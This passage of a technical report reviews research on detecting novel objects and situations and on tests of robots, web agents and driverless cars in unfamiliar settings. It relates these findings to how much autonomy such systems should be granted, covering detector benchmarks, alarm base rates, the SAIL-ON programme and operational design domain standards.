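Vaze and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet against two sets of 1,000 unfamiliar types, one similar in meaning to the known types and one less so. Networks that classified known types more accurately still tended to be better at recognising unfamiliar ones, with a correlation of 0.88 for the more similar set and 0.63 for the other. One network's AUROC was 78.7% on the less similar set and 72.8% on the more similar one, whereas increasing the number of unknown types from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Under the counting formula in the previous section, that increase would raise openness from 0.18 to 0.59. This is strong evidence against basing a cap on autonomy on the number of unknown types, since their similarity to the known types matters much more.

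### The familiarity hypothesis

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed an explanation for why raw scores work. A network learns *features*, internal signals that respond to patterns such as fur or wheels, and computes each raw score as a weighted sum of them. They hypothesise that a novel object gets low scores mainly because it lacks familiar features, rather than because the network responds to anything new about it.

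In a network trained on six types from a standard collection, images of known types activated about ten features above a chosen level, while images of novel types activated about six. To test whether the missing features belonged to the objects or the background, Dietterich and Guyer blurred only the objects in photographs of known types and noted which features changed. In the novel image with the lowest top score, weaker responses from features that normally indicate a known object lowered the score by 6.2, while all other kinds of feature contributed 1.3.

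The hypothesis predicts false alarms when something hides part of a familiar object. A blurring experiment supported this, as AUROC fell from 67% to 54% when the known objects were blurred and the novel ones sharp. A robot that relied on such a detector might stop for every box half hidden behind a pallet. The hypothesis also predicts that training on extra types of object will help, even if the detector does not use their scores later. Adding 80 types to a network that had to recognise only ten raised AUROC from 76% to 89%, which suggests that a household robot's makers should train it on far more types of object than it has to handle.

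Missed novelties are more worrying. If an oxygen hose lies in front of a familiar armchair, a detector that scores the whole picture may miss the hose because the armchair supplies plenty of familiar features. Dietterich and Guyer recommend finding each object first and scoring it separately, but this works only if the software separates the hose from the chair. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) builds on the hypothesis and argues that detectors relying only on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies made up of truly new ones. A network can also confidently mistake a novel type for a similar known one, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls a "familiarity trap".

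Some of the evidence for the hypothesis has held up less well. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that raw scores would beat the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average for each known type. Raw scores did so easily in their tests, by 88% to 60% on one collection. But in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a comparison of 21 detectors, a method from the Mahalanobis family was the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every network. Perhaps newer networks have learned features for so many things that a novel object now stands out by the features it has. If so, the missing-features account fits the networks of 2022 better than those of 2026.

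### Shared benchmarks

Researchers used to choose their own known and unknown types, which made results hard to compare. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, tested about 40 methods on shared collections, separating "near" unknowns, which are hard to tell from known types, from "far" ones, which are obviously strange. With a standard network trained on ImageNet, the basic softmax method had an AUROC of 76.0% on near unknowns and 85.2% on far ones. OpenMax scored 74.8% and 89.3%, and using the network's largest raw score gave 76.5% and 89.6%. The best unaided method, ASH, reached 78.2% and 95.7%. Years of work had therefore added more than ten points on far unknowns but only about two on near ones. ASH also did much worse on networks with a different architecture, and no method was best on every collection.

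Near unknowns became even harder to detect when the known images varied more. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted photographs, drawings and other unusual images of known types, which a good detector should accept as known. The softmax method's AUROC on near unknowns fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods lost more than ten points. A robot could similarly mistake a known object seen through a dirty lens for an unknown one.

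Scores have risen since then. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports results for a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, on the same five collections of unknowns. Thresholding its largest raw score gave an average AUROC of 90.3%, with 84.1% and 88.8% on the two near collections. Average FPR@95 was still 31%. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the network had earlier been trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger dataset that supplies the "unknown" types for one of the near collections. Vaze and colleagues had noticed the same problem with a network in their tests.

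*Fi-ImageNet-1k* avoids some of these difficulties by taking its unknowns from ImageNet's own test images. The best combination of network and detector had an FPR@95 of 64.4%, which would be too high for a working robot under either meaning of the measure. The paper also cleaned 11 older collections, which lowered their average FPR@95 from 22.6% to 12.2%. Nearly half of the apparent errors on those collections therefore seem to have come from faults in the tests.

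Averages can also hide differences between known types, across which performance can vary dramatically, according to *GHOST*, a paper on fairness in open-set recognition. An average false-alarm rate of 5% might combine a rate of 1% for boxes with 40% for people in wheelchairs, and a regulator who saw only the average would approve the system for both.

In other fields, detectors range from very good to useless. *CAPTA* (2026) describes a program that identifies which language model is running an AI agent. In a test with 20 known models and 5 unknown ones, it detected 89.9% of the unknown ones, with a target of wrongly rejecting 5% of the known ones. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on predictions of materials' properties in 264 settings. Every detector that used no examples of novelty had a median AUROC within one point of guessing. A good result on photographs is therefore little reason to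 trust a detector on other data, such as an agent's web pages or a factory's pressure readings.

### Models that know almost everything

Vision-language models seemed to offer a way to recognise the unknown, because they learn from enormous numbers of captioned pictures on the internet. A model such as CLIP converts a picture and a set of phrases into lists of numbers and picks the phrase whose numbers are closest to the picture's. Users can supply any phrases, so the model has no fixed set of types.

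*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) showed that the user's list of labels makes the model closed-set again. If the list contains only "box", "pallet" and "person", the model will label an oxygen hose as one of these, even if its training data included thousands of them.

To measure the effect, Miller and colleagues gave six of these models 50,000 ImageNet photographs, first with all 1,000 names to choose from and then with the correct name removed. Every answer in the second round was wrong, so a good system would have had low confidence in all of them. With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first round, only 46% to 58% of all accepted answers were correct. Those percentages depend on the test's very high share of unlisted objects, but they imply that the models still gave a listed name to 53% to 69%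 of such objects. When the threshold was raised until 95% of accepted answers were correct, the models kept at most 11% of their correct answers.

As Miller and colleagues added more names to the list, the models became worse both at naming listed objects and at rejecting unlisted ones. Adding nonsense words such as "braxl", which the models could match to unlisted objects, worked better. With 2,500 such words, the model ImageBind made fewer than half as many errors on unlisted objects, but its accuracy on listed ones fell from 76.8% to 68.4%.

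The same paper tested seven programs that both locate and name the objects in a picture. When the correct names were missing, they produced between 20 and 300 wrong detections per photograph, and low confidence did not reliably identify these errors. Self-driving cars depend on this kind of software, and manufacturers keep inventing new vehicles, such as the electric unicycles and roller skis that Dietterich and Guyer mention. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, reports that combining images with text has expanded what software can detect, but that locating objects precisely needs considerable work. A car can still often brake for a solid object in its lane without knowing what it is.

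Newer models can answer without any list. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) compares how well such models name objects freely and choose from supplied names. LLaVA-OneVision was right 62% of the time when it answered freely and 43% with the list, while InternVL3.5 scored 59% and 64%. Answering freely therefore need not reduce accuracy much, and it removes the restriction that Miller and colleagues found. The models also sometimes gave answers outside the supplied list. Tests normally count these as mistakes, but in an open scene such an answer may be what the operator needs.

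*OODBench* (2026) argues that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data is ill-defined for models trained on very large datasets, so researchers can no longer create an unknown just by holding back a category. Even if a robot's vision model can name an oxygen hose, the hose can still count as novel if nobody has tested what the robot does after identifying it. Naming the hose helps only if the robot also works out that it must not pull on it.

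The newest models don't recognise everything either. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 vision-language models on 30,752 images covering 560 concepts. All 37 did worse on a harder subset, and later models were not necessarily better than earlier ones. *MMOOC* (2026) tested whether models that answer questions about pictures would decline when a question had no proper answer. The strong models usually noticed when a question assumed something false about the picture, but most models had difficulty with uncertain spatial and physical situations. The paper concludes that reliable refusal in open-ended conversations "remains far from solved." A robot deciding whether it can push something aside needs to recognise this kind of spatial and physical uncertainty.

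### Who answers the alarms

Even a much better detector would cause difficulties where novelty is rare. Consider the earlier warehouse robot, for which 0.25% of encounters are novel, and suppose that its detector catches 95% of novel entities with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Over 10,000 encounters:

- 25 entities are novel, and the detector flags 95% of them, or about 24.
- 9,975 entities are known, and the detector flags 5% of them, or about 499.

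A person who checks the alarms will find something novel about once in every 22. The usual tests don't show this because, as *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes, they typically contain equal numbers of familiar and novel examples. With 5,000 of each, the same detector would raise 4,750 true alarms and 250 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be correct. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases because AUROC does not depend on how common novel examples are.

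At 1,000 encounters a day, the robot would call for help about 52 times a day. If each call took two minutes, one robot would need about an hour and three quarters of a person's time each day, and a fleet of a hundred would need about 22 people working eight-hour shifts. Nearly all of the calls would be false alarms about ordinary boxes. Many of these people would probably begin to approve without looking, and their approval would then no longer be a real check. About once every eight days, the detector would also miss a novel entity, and the robot would not call for help.

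For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.24% without any loss of detection. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more novelties. A second detector could check the first one's alarms. If it were equally good and its errors were independent of the first one's, about 23 true alarms and 25 false ones would remain. But two detectors that both depend on familiar features would probably make many of the same mistakes, for example when a pallet hides most of a box.

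The robot could also respond to an alarm by slowing down, looking from another angle or going round the object, and call a person only if it remained unsure. A false alarm that delays the robot by three seconds is tolerable even 50 times a day. This is a good reason to judge a detector together with the response it triggers, since the same false-alarm rate can be harmless in a slow warehouse robot and dangerous in a car that brakes hard on a motorway.

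In more open scenes, the alarms would be more trustworthy but the robot would be less safe. If 10% of encounters were novel, the detector would raise 950 true alarms and 450 false ones over 10,000 encounters, so most calls would be worthwhile. It would also miss 50 novel entities instead of one or two. A detector with these error rates could therefore support a graded cap that depends on how often novelty occurs and how much harm a miss could do, but it would not justify ignoring openness.

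### Unknowns that researchers chose

The detector's 95% rate was itself measured in a test. Researchers take the unknown objects for such tests from existing photographs, mostly by choosing whole categories named in a dictionary or database. They give no special weight to objects that could hurt someone if a robot mishandled them. A detector might catch 95% of unfamiliar birds and furniture but only half of the hoses and medical devices in a stranger's home.

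The choice of test images can also introduce clues unrelated to novelty. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* traces an inflated gain in detection to the identity of the datasets. If the known and unknown pictures come from different collections, a detector can score well by picking up differences in how people took or processed them. The wording of a question can also reveal that it is unanswerable. In *MMOOC*, several models did well at refusing unanswerable questions about pictures even without the pictures, which suggests that the wording was enough or that the models were just cautious. Neither shortcut would help a robot whose camera records familiar and novel objects in the same room.

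Hostile inputs are rare in the main benchmarks. Bendale and Boult excluded adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause a particular mistake, from their experiments because the result would depend mostly on which ones they chose to make. They expected OpenMax to reject an image of a hammerhead shark disguised as a scuba diver, but to accept one disguised as a great white shark. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that existing attack methods would easily raise one raw score enough to hide a novel object. An attacker could also cause false alarms by lowering the scores of familiar objects, which could make a delivery robot stop at every doorway or lead its operators to turn the detector off.

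## Robots and agents tested in unfamiliar surroundings

An agent may act sensibly around something it has failed to recognise, or recognise something new and still handle it badly. Detection scores alone aren't enough to decide how much it should do without supervision. Researchers have also tested how agents act by changing the rules of games partway through, putting robots in strangers' homes and sending software agents to live websites. Training in many places can remove most of the disadvantage of being somewhere new, but the novelty in the robot tests is mostly new instances of familiar types.

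### Changing the game partway through

From 2019 to 2023 the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, describe how ten teams built agents and six other teams devised surprises for them. The testers kept their surprises secret, so that nobody could design an agent around them. The programme sorted novelties into eight types, illustrated here with chess:

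| Type of novelty | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board gains extra columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also costs the player a piece |
| Environment | Every three turns, all the pieces shift forward one square |
| Goals | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type |
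| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, by Doctor, Task and colleagues, reproduces an earlier version of the list, which had "rules" (constraints that affect every entity) in place of "environment". Both lists include changes that don't involve novel entities in this report's sense. For example, an opponent who starts thinking for longer is still the same type of opponent.

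The tests used games such as Monopoly, Angry Birds and a version of Minecraft, as well as image recognition. An agent played a series of games, and at some point the testers introduced a change without telling it and left the change in place. They then compared the agent with a baseline that had no means of adapting:

reaction performance = agent's score after the change / baseline's score before the change

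If the baseline won 60% of its games before the change and the agent won 45% after it, reaction performance was 0.75. The testers calculated this for all the games after the change and separately for the first tenth of them. The early figure matters more for decisions about autonomy. An agent can lose seven games of Monopoly without harming anyone while it adapts, but a household robot could injure someone by pulling out an oxygen hose even once.

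*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports results for a Monopoly agent playing against three simple opponents. The agent won 76% of unmodified games. After the hardest changes involving new classes of things, it won 29%, barely more than the 25% that four equal players would average. But after some changes to the attributes of existing things, it won 94%, presumably because the new game suited it better. How well the agent detected changes was not closely related to how often it won. In one group of tests, its detection score was 32%, yet it won 82% of its games.

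Holder and colleagues likewise conclude from the whole programme that how well agents reacted to novelty did not depend directly on how accurately they detected it. Some agents were unaffected because their methods never relied on the detail that had changed. This weakens the case for making novelty detection a condition of autonomy, at least for agents that demonstrably cope without it.

In *OpenMIND*, Musliner, Pelican and colleagues describe another difficulty with the detection scores. A partly random false alarm increased their agent's correct detections, because most of the scored trials contained something to detect. Removing the false alarm lowered both correct detections and false positives. The agent also had to learn when novelty was worth ignoring. In the Minecraft-like game, an axe made trees easier to cut, but making one from a new recipe took more effort than the axe could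 save in a single game.

Holder and colleagues report that people still did better than the agents on *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical puzzles with novelties. Those agents are several years old, so the size of the gap in 2026 is unclear.

### Adapting to lasting change

*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) describes what an agent would need in order to recover from such changes by itself. Langley imagines an underwater vehicle, built for work near the surface off one coast, that enters a new region. Unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers, currents drag it off course and chemicals from a volcanic vent degrade its batteries. The vehicle has to detect that its expectations have failed, find the cause and correct the faulty part of its knowledge, using limited experience and while continuing its mission.

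Langley proposes plotting an agent's performance over time and marking when each change occurs. Performance should drop after each change and then recover, making a scalloped curve. The changes should come at random times to keep the agent from anticipating them, so he suggests measuring the delay before detection separately from the speed of recovery, and averaging over tens of runs. He also predicts that a change affecting everything, such as thicker seawater, will reduce performance more than a local change. He expects the agent to recover from it faster, however, because every movement gives the agent more evidence.

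SAIL-ON tested parts of this plan. Agents that could characterise a novelty did not adapt significantly better than those that could not, so Langley's diagnostic step may often be unnecessary. The plan also relies on changes lasting. On the hypothetical Oak Street described earlier, almost every surprise is of a different type, so learning from one does little to prepare a car for the next. Recovery curves are most useful where the same few new things keep appearing, as on Elm Street.

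Doctor and colleagues describe a different problem with a real underwater vehicle. Engineers developed its planning software in a simulator, where sensor readings changed only when something had really changed. At sea the readings were noisy. With noisy readings, software of this kind keeps reporting discrepancies and making new plans, and the vehicle may freeze, drift off course and lose contact with its operators. The engineers fixed the problem by simplifying the sensor data before it reached the planner. Giving the software a longer list of sea creatures would not have helped, but someone who saw only the results could have concluded that the sea was too open an environment for the vehicle.

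### Robots in strangers' homes

The robots mentioned earlier that tidied three unfamiliar homes ran on *π0.5*, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a wheeled robot with two arms. Its training data included about 400 hours of similar robots doing chores in about 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. In the new homes it put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. The researchers ran ten trials of each task in each setting and scored the share of steps completed, so moving half the dishes earned about 50%.

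A separate experiment measured how much the unfamiliarity itself mattered. The team trained versions of the model on 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of training examples the same, and tested them in mock homes. Average performance on the chores generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as a control trained in the test homes.

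This is probably the best evidence against a strict gate on autonomy in open scenes, but it has three weaknesses. First, the test covered only three homes. A robot that does well in three randomly chosen homes could still do badly in as many as 63% of homes, at 95% confidence. Second, the score counts completed steps, not damage. A robot could get full marks for putting every dish in the sink even if it pulled out an oxygen hose on the way, and this one had no separate collision detection. Third, the tasks used objects that people would expect in a kitchen or bedroom.

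*π0.5* reports tests on types of object that were absent from the robot data. The robot succeeded with 94% of these and with 83% of objects from familiar types. Unfamiliarity can't have made the task easier, so the gap must be due to some other difference between the two sets, or to chance. The comparison between versions of the model is more informative. Without the web data, success on the unfamiliar types fell to 74%, while success on the familiar ones barely changed. Many of the "unseen" objects had probably appeared in web pictures, even though no robot had handled them in training.

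The robot made some mistakes because drawers had unfamiliar handles or cabinets were physically hard to open. Others came from partial visibility, when its arm hid the spill it was supposed to wipe. It also repeatedly opened and closed a drawer while putting things away, which could happen in any home. Only the handles seem to be a problem of novelty, and even they may be new instances of a known type.

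Its successor was tested on robot bodies for which it had no data on the task. *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model transferred skills to these bodies. At folding shirts, it matched people who operated the new robot remotely without having practiced on it.

### How quickly more places help

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured the benefit of varied training data in more than 15,000 trials on real robots. People used hand-held grippers to demonstrate tasks such as pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its mat. The researchers varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations used in training. Robots trained in 32 places, with a different object and 50 demonstrations in each, succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts across four tasks when tested in eight new places with new objects. Adding more demonstrations in the same places soon stopped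 improving performance.

The shortfall from a perfect score followed a rough power law:

shortfall = β × (number of places)^α

Here α is negative, and the researchers fitted both constants to the results. On the mouse-placement task, the score was 0.93 with 32 places, and they predicted that reaching 0.99 would take 1,191. By that estimate, halving the shortfall takes nearly four times as many places. This is feasible for a task that is already close to reliable, but each further improvement takes more places than the last.

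Success rates also varied widely between places. Success at pouring water averaged 85% across the eight new places, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so a robot that is good enough on average may be poor in a particular kitchen. Every new object belonged to the same category as the training objects. The experiment therefore shows that robots can learn to cope with mugs and rooms they have never seen, but it doesn't show how they would handle a new type of object.

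Later studies suggest that the benefit of variety depends on what varies. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) improved robots by having them practise many tasks. The gains carried over to other scenes and object types, but only if the training tasks required a wide range of solution strategies. This transfer was strongest when the robots also learned to estimate the value of each possible action. The number of scenes a robot has trained in should therefore count for little if they are nearly identical, such as a thousand similar hotel rooms.

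The rate of improvement also varies. *RoMA* (2026) increased the number of computer-generated training environments from 100 to 5,000 and tested the robot on a benchmark it had not trained for. Success rose from 11% to 56%, so halving the failure rate took 50 times as many environments. A regulator therefore couldn't set a robot's permitted autonomy directly from the number of environments it trained in.

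### Set tasks and open-ended requests

In *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how a robot performs when it has to decide for itself what needs doing. They measured and photographed a room in a real home, reconstructed it in simulation and rearranged it into 50 layouts. The set tasks included 18 short chores, such as hanging up a cap, and eight longer ones. Other tests covered finding out what needed attention, choosing an item to suit a user's preferences, recovering from a missed grasp and coping with disturbances, such as somebody moving the coffee machine while the robot pours in the beans. In four open-ended scenarios (preparing dinner, hosting guests, getting ready to leave and tidying the room), the robot had information about the user and the household but no list of tasks.

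The best system averaged 48.5 out of 100 across the set tests and 15.4 in the open-ended scenarios. It combined OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, with InternVLA-A1.5, a model trained to control robots. Codex could write control code or use the robot model for difficult movements. InternVLA-A1.5 alone scored 18.0 and 1.0, and π0.5 alone scored 11.9 and 1.1.

The systems failed for different reasons. Robot models working alone rarely explored, and InternVLA-A1.5 made no progress during 88% of its time in the open-ended scenarios. Systems with a coding agent usually planned sensibly but executed their plans badly. They then kept retrying one chore instead of moving on to the others. The best system made relevant contact with only 15% of the tasks in a scenario.

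The open-ended scenarios used the same catalogue of layouts and the same kinds of chore as the set tests, so scene openness does not explain the fall from 48.5 to 15.4. The requests differed, because the open-ended ones required the robot to find the tasks, put them in order and keep going after a failure. The scoring also differed, since some of the set tests required only that the robot touch the right object. A limit on autonomy based only on the room would be the same for "hang up the cap" and "get ready for guests", although the robot is much less reliable at the second.

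The simulation seems to be a reasonable guide to how the systems perform in the real room. On a matched selection of tests, Codex without the robot model averaged 34.2 on set tests in simulation and 31.9 in reality, and its open-ended score fell from 8.7 to 6.0. But all 50 layouts derive from one home, so the benchmark can't measure how the systems would perform across a city's homes.

### Copies of websites and live ones

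Researchers who test software agents can store copies of web pages or run their own versions of whole sites, as the WebArena benchmark does. Even a large copy is a closed scene. But a live site may present a redesigned menu, a new cookie notice or a check meant to keep automated visitors out.

Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark from 2025, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. OpenAI's Operator agent completed about 61% of them and another agent, Browser Use, about 30%. Browser Use's developers had previously reported 89% on another benchmark, WebVoyager. Much of that difference is due to WebVoyager's easier tasks and more lenient grading. Both benchmarks use live websites, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of moving from a closed scene to an open one. Web agents have improved considerably since then, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

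Researchers could isolate the effect of openness by giving one agent the same task on a live site and on a copy made that day, with the same grader for both. This comparison would cover only ordinary surprises, so attacks through web pages would need separate tests.

### Open to one agent, familiar to another

GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model without special training in controlling a robot's motors. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) found that it succeeded 22.5% of the time on average on the robot benchmark RoboDojo, about three percentage points more than the best publicly ranked robot model. Results varied widely by task. Astra succeeded 60% of the time on one task where the best robot model succeeded 0.7% of the time, but it never succeeded on another where that model succeeded 90% of the time. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026)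 reports that Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials on a different benchmark, which supplies no training data for its tasks, while the robot model π0.5 succeeded in 18.

Part of this is a difference in skill, since Astra did worse on RoboDojo's precision and memory tasks. But part of it probably reflects what each model learned beforehand. A table covered with odd objects may be entirely familiar to a model trained on much of the internet but contain much that is new to one trained mainly on robot demonstrations.

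A stranger's home is still an open scene for both models, but how often each agent will meet something novel depends on its training. In practice, the same home can be wide open for one robot and nearly closed for another. A gate should therefore depend on the agent's training as well as the job and the place. An operator would also need to repeat the frozen-list test after a major software update, even if the building had not changed.

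Training data is a poor basis for deciding when to grant autonomy if the developer doesn't disclose it or if it is too large to search. Familiarity with a scene doesn't guarantee competence either. In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026), robots trained on large and varied data did better at sites they had never seen than robots trained only at those sites. One site-specific model only drove straight ahead and never succeeded. Adding data from the test sites to the large collection helped very little.

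That study and the π0.5 experiment each compare an agent that is new to a place with a similar agent that has trained there, on the same tasks. The difference between their scores estimates how much unfamiliarity lowers performance, and the trained agent's failures reflect how hard the tasks are. Most of the other tests lack this control. Holder and colleagues concede that SAIL-ON found no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, and that difficulty depends heavily on the agent.

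*Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) proposes separating the sources of novelty further, with tests of a new object in a known place, a known task in a new place, a new task in a known place, and a new combination of task and place. It would hold the amount of training data fixed while varying the number of contributors, places and objects, and weight the results by how often people request each kind of work. For safety, it would make sense to weight them by possible harm as well, since a robot may often have to move around an unfamiliar oxygen hose that people rarely ask it to handle.

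Even a well-controlled comparison of familiar and unfamiliar settings can mislead if the agent is weak. A robot that drops half the dishes in every home will do no worse in a new one. Anyone deciding whether it may work alone needs both its failure rate in a familiar home and how much that rate changes in a new one.

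## Rules that limit where driverless cars may operate

Regulators already grant driverless cars autonomy according to where they drive. A robotaxi may be allowed to carry passengers without a driver on one street but not on the next. Its permission depends on its *operational design domain* (ODD), the stated conditions in which its makers designed it to operate. The term comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering society SAE International. *Defining the operating environment*, by the York safety researcher Hawkins, explains that these conditions include weather, geography, time of day and whether particular traffic or road features are present.

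J3016 also defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a person drives or supervises throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself within its ODD, but a person in the driver's seat must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no human fallback inside its ODD, because it can bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. A Level 5 car has no domain limit, so it can drive wherever a competent person could. Robotaxis are Level 4, but so is a shuttle on a private road between a car park and an airport terminal, so the level doesn't indicate how open the scene is.

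Some ODDs are very narrow. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, worked only in heavy traffic on German motorways, at up to 60 km/h, with at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnels (Shakeri, 2024, *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles*). The car could check each of these conditions itself or by using its map.

### A sample ODD

The international standard ISO 34503 provides a common vocabulary for writing an ODD. It divides the attributes into scenery (roads, junctions and other structures, including temporary ones), environmental conditions (weather, light, airborne particles and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own motion). A short ODD for an imaginary robotaxi might read:

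| Attribute | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped, paved streets in one city district | Motorways, tunnels, level crossings |
| Environmental conditions | Day and night, dry weather or light rain, working phone signal | Snow, ice, floods, visibility below 150 metres |
| Dynamic elements | Cars, lorries, buses, bicycles, pedestrians, emergency vehicles; own speed up to 35 mph | Trams |

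This ODD does keep some entities away. The car will not meet a tram if the district has no tracks, and it is unlikely to meet a snowplough if the company recalls its fleet before snow falls. Somebody can check these conditions before the trip starts.

A ladder that has fallen off a van could be on any of these streets in any weather. The company could add "fallen ladders" to the excluded column so that the car would not need to recognise them, but the car would have to recognise the ladder to detect that it had left its ODD.

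A police officer's hand signals are hard for a driverless car to handle, because the officer may overrule a green light or direct the car the wrong way up a one-way street and out of the district where it may operate. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, list many other things a car may have to deal with, including civilians directing traffic, parades, spilled cargo and low-flying aircraft. They expect any such list to be incomplete, and argue that restricting a car to a geographical area is far from enough to make testing manageable.

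*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) separates the operational design domain (ODD) from the *operational domain*, meaning the surroundings themselves, and argues that ISO 34503's attributes describe the surroundings. A company can write its ODD correctly and still send its cars into streets that contain things nobody wrote down.

### What the car does at the edge

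A Level 4 car's fallback is to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car should stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². Stopping from 50 km/h at that rate takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. The car may set off again only after its own checks or a human operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

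This works well for rain, which the car can measure and which usually leaves time to find a side street. The car gets less warning of the ladder. At 35 mph it would need about 31 metres to stop at the normal rate, so if it first saw the ladder 25 metres away, it would have to brake harder or swerve. The EU rules treat such manoeuvres separately, as emergency operation. Stopping can also do harm, for example by blocking a fire engine.

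Sometimes the car could continue under tighter limits. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, propose a "reduced" domain for such cases. Safety analysts work out beforehand which combinations of faults and conditions, such as a failed sensor in poor light, require restrictions and which require a stop or a human takeover. This is a kind of graded cap, but it is based on known faults and conditions rather than openness.

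None of these responses will start if the car mistakes an unlisted object for an ordinary patch of road.

### Hazards nobody has found yet

Another standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. A camera may work exactly as its makers intended and still miss a cyclist against a low sun. The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
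|---|---|---|
| Known | The car passes a parked van on a dry street | Low sun hides a cyclist, and the developers know that it can |
| Unknown | A new sculpture stands on the pavement, and the car drives past it | The car takes a fallen ladder for road markings, and nobody has foreseen this |

Developers try to reduce the risk from known hazards by improving the car or by narrowing its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions it is designed to drive in. They also search for unknown hazards so that they can address those too. But they can't write an ODD to exclude a hazard they don't know about.

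A scenario can be unknown even when everything in it is familiar. Low sun, a wet road and a white lorry might all be on the developers' lists even though nobody has tested them together. A closed scene can therefore have many unknown hazards if it is complex enough.

To argue that the unknown hazardous group is small enough, developers first use analysis, simulation, test tracks and public roads to look for *triggering conditions*, the features of a scene that can set off dangerous behaviour. They then choose an acceptable rate of harm, gather evidence that the car stays below it, and continue to monitor the car after release. Rabe (2026) notes that ISO 21448 still lacks explicit support for managing the data sets that machine-learning systems depend on.

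Getting enough evidence about rare harms is difficult. By the rule of three, a company would need 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles. A thousand cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would take six years, and the software and the streets would surely change in that time. Developers therefore also count milder events, such as minor collisions and hard braking, and infer the risk of serious ones from them. This inference is reasonable for hazards that usually cause near misses before they cause deaths, but weak for a hazard that appears once and kills somebody. There may be many hazards of the second kind if the tail of rare hazards is heavy.

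### Whether anyone could describe the whole domain

Osborne and Hawkins argue that a complete description of safe operation in a complex open world "could be an intractable task". With ordinary machines, engineers can rely on a human operator to react to the unexpected. Without an operator, they need to understand the hazards beforehand, which makes a complete description more important and harder to achieve.

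Osborne and Hawkins consider two ways to describe a robot's surroundings. The first is to classify every conceivable object, down to people's clothing and the castors on office chairs. This produces a great deal of detail, most of it irrelevant to safety, and may lead engineers to build recognition abilities the robot does not need. Osborne and Hawkins prefer to start with a few broad categories, such as moving and stationary objects, and add detail only where a safety analysis shows it is needed. For example, a slippery floor or a wet camera lens matters, but whether the moisture came from rain or a spilled drink may not.

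This fits the earlier principle of sorting entities by how the agent should treat them. It also helps with the ladder, because a car that keeps clear of every solid object doesn't need to recognize a ladder. It doesn't help with the police officer, because a car that treats the officer only as a moving object to avoid will keep a safe distance and ignore the signal. An analysis can show that hand signals matter only if someone has thought to include them.

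Published lists can remind engineers of conditions to consider when defining an operational design domain (ODD). Hawkins finds the considerable overlap between the lists reassuring, but adds that none is guaranteed to be complete. The overlap is weaker evidence than it appears, since several of the lists came from reviews of the existing literature and could share its omissions. Hawkins also recommends updating an ODD as experience accumulates, which is sensible, but cars will encounter some omitted conditions before engineers add them.

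Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that the conditions in which a neural network works reliably may not match the ones its engineers wrote down, because people describe a domain in terms of roads, weather and traffic, whereas the network receives arrays of numbers. In one of their examples, an image-recognition program labels street art on a building as a bus. Most ODDs would include a dry street in daylight, and the usual attributes would not indicate that a painting there could be a problem. Conversely, conditions that are difficult for people, such as fog, may be less difficult for the network.

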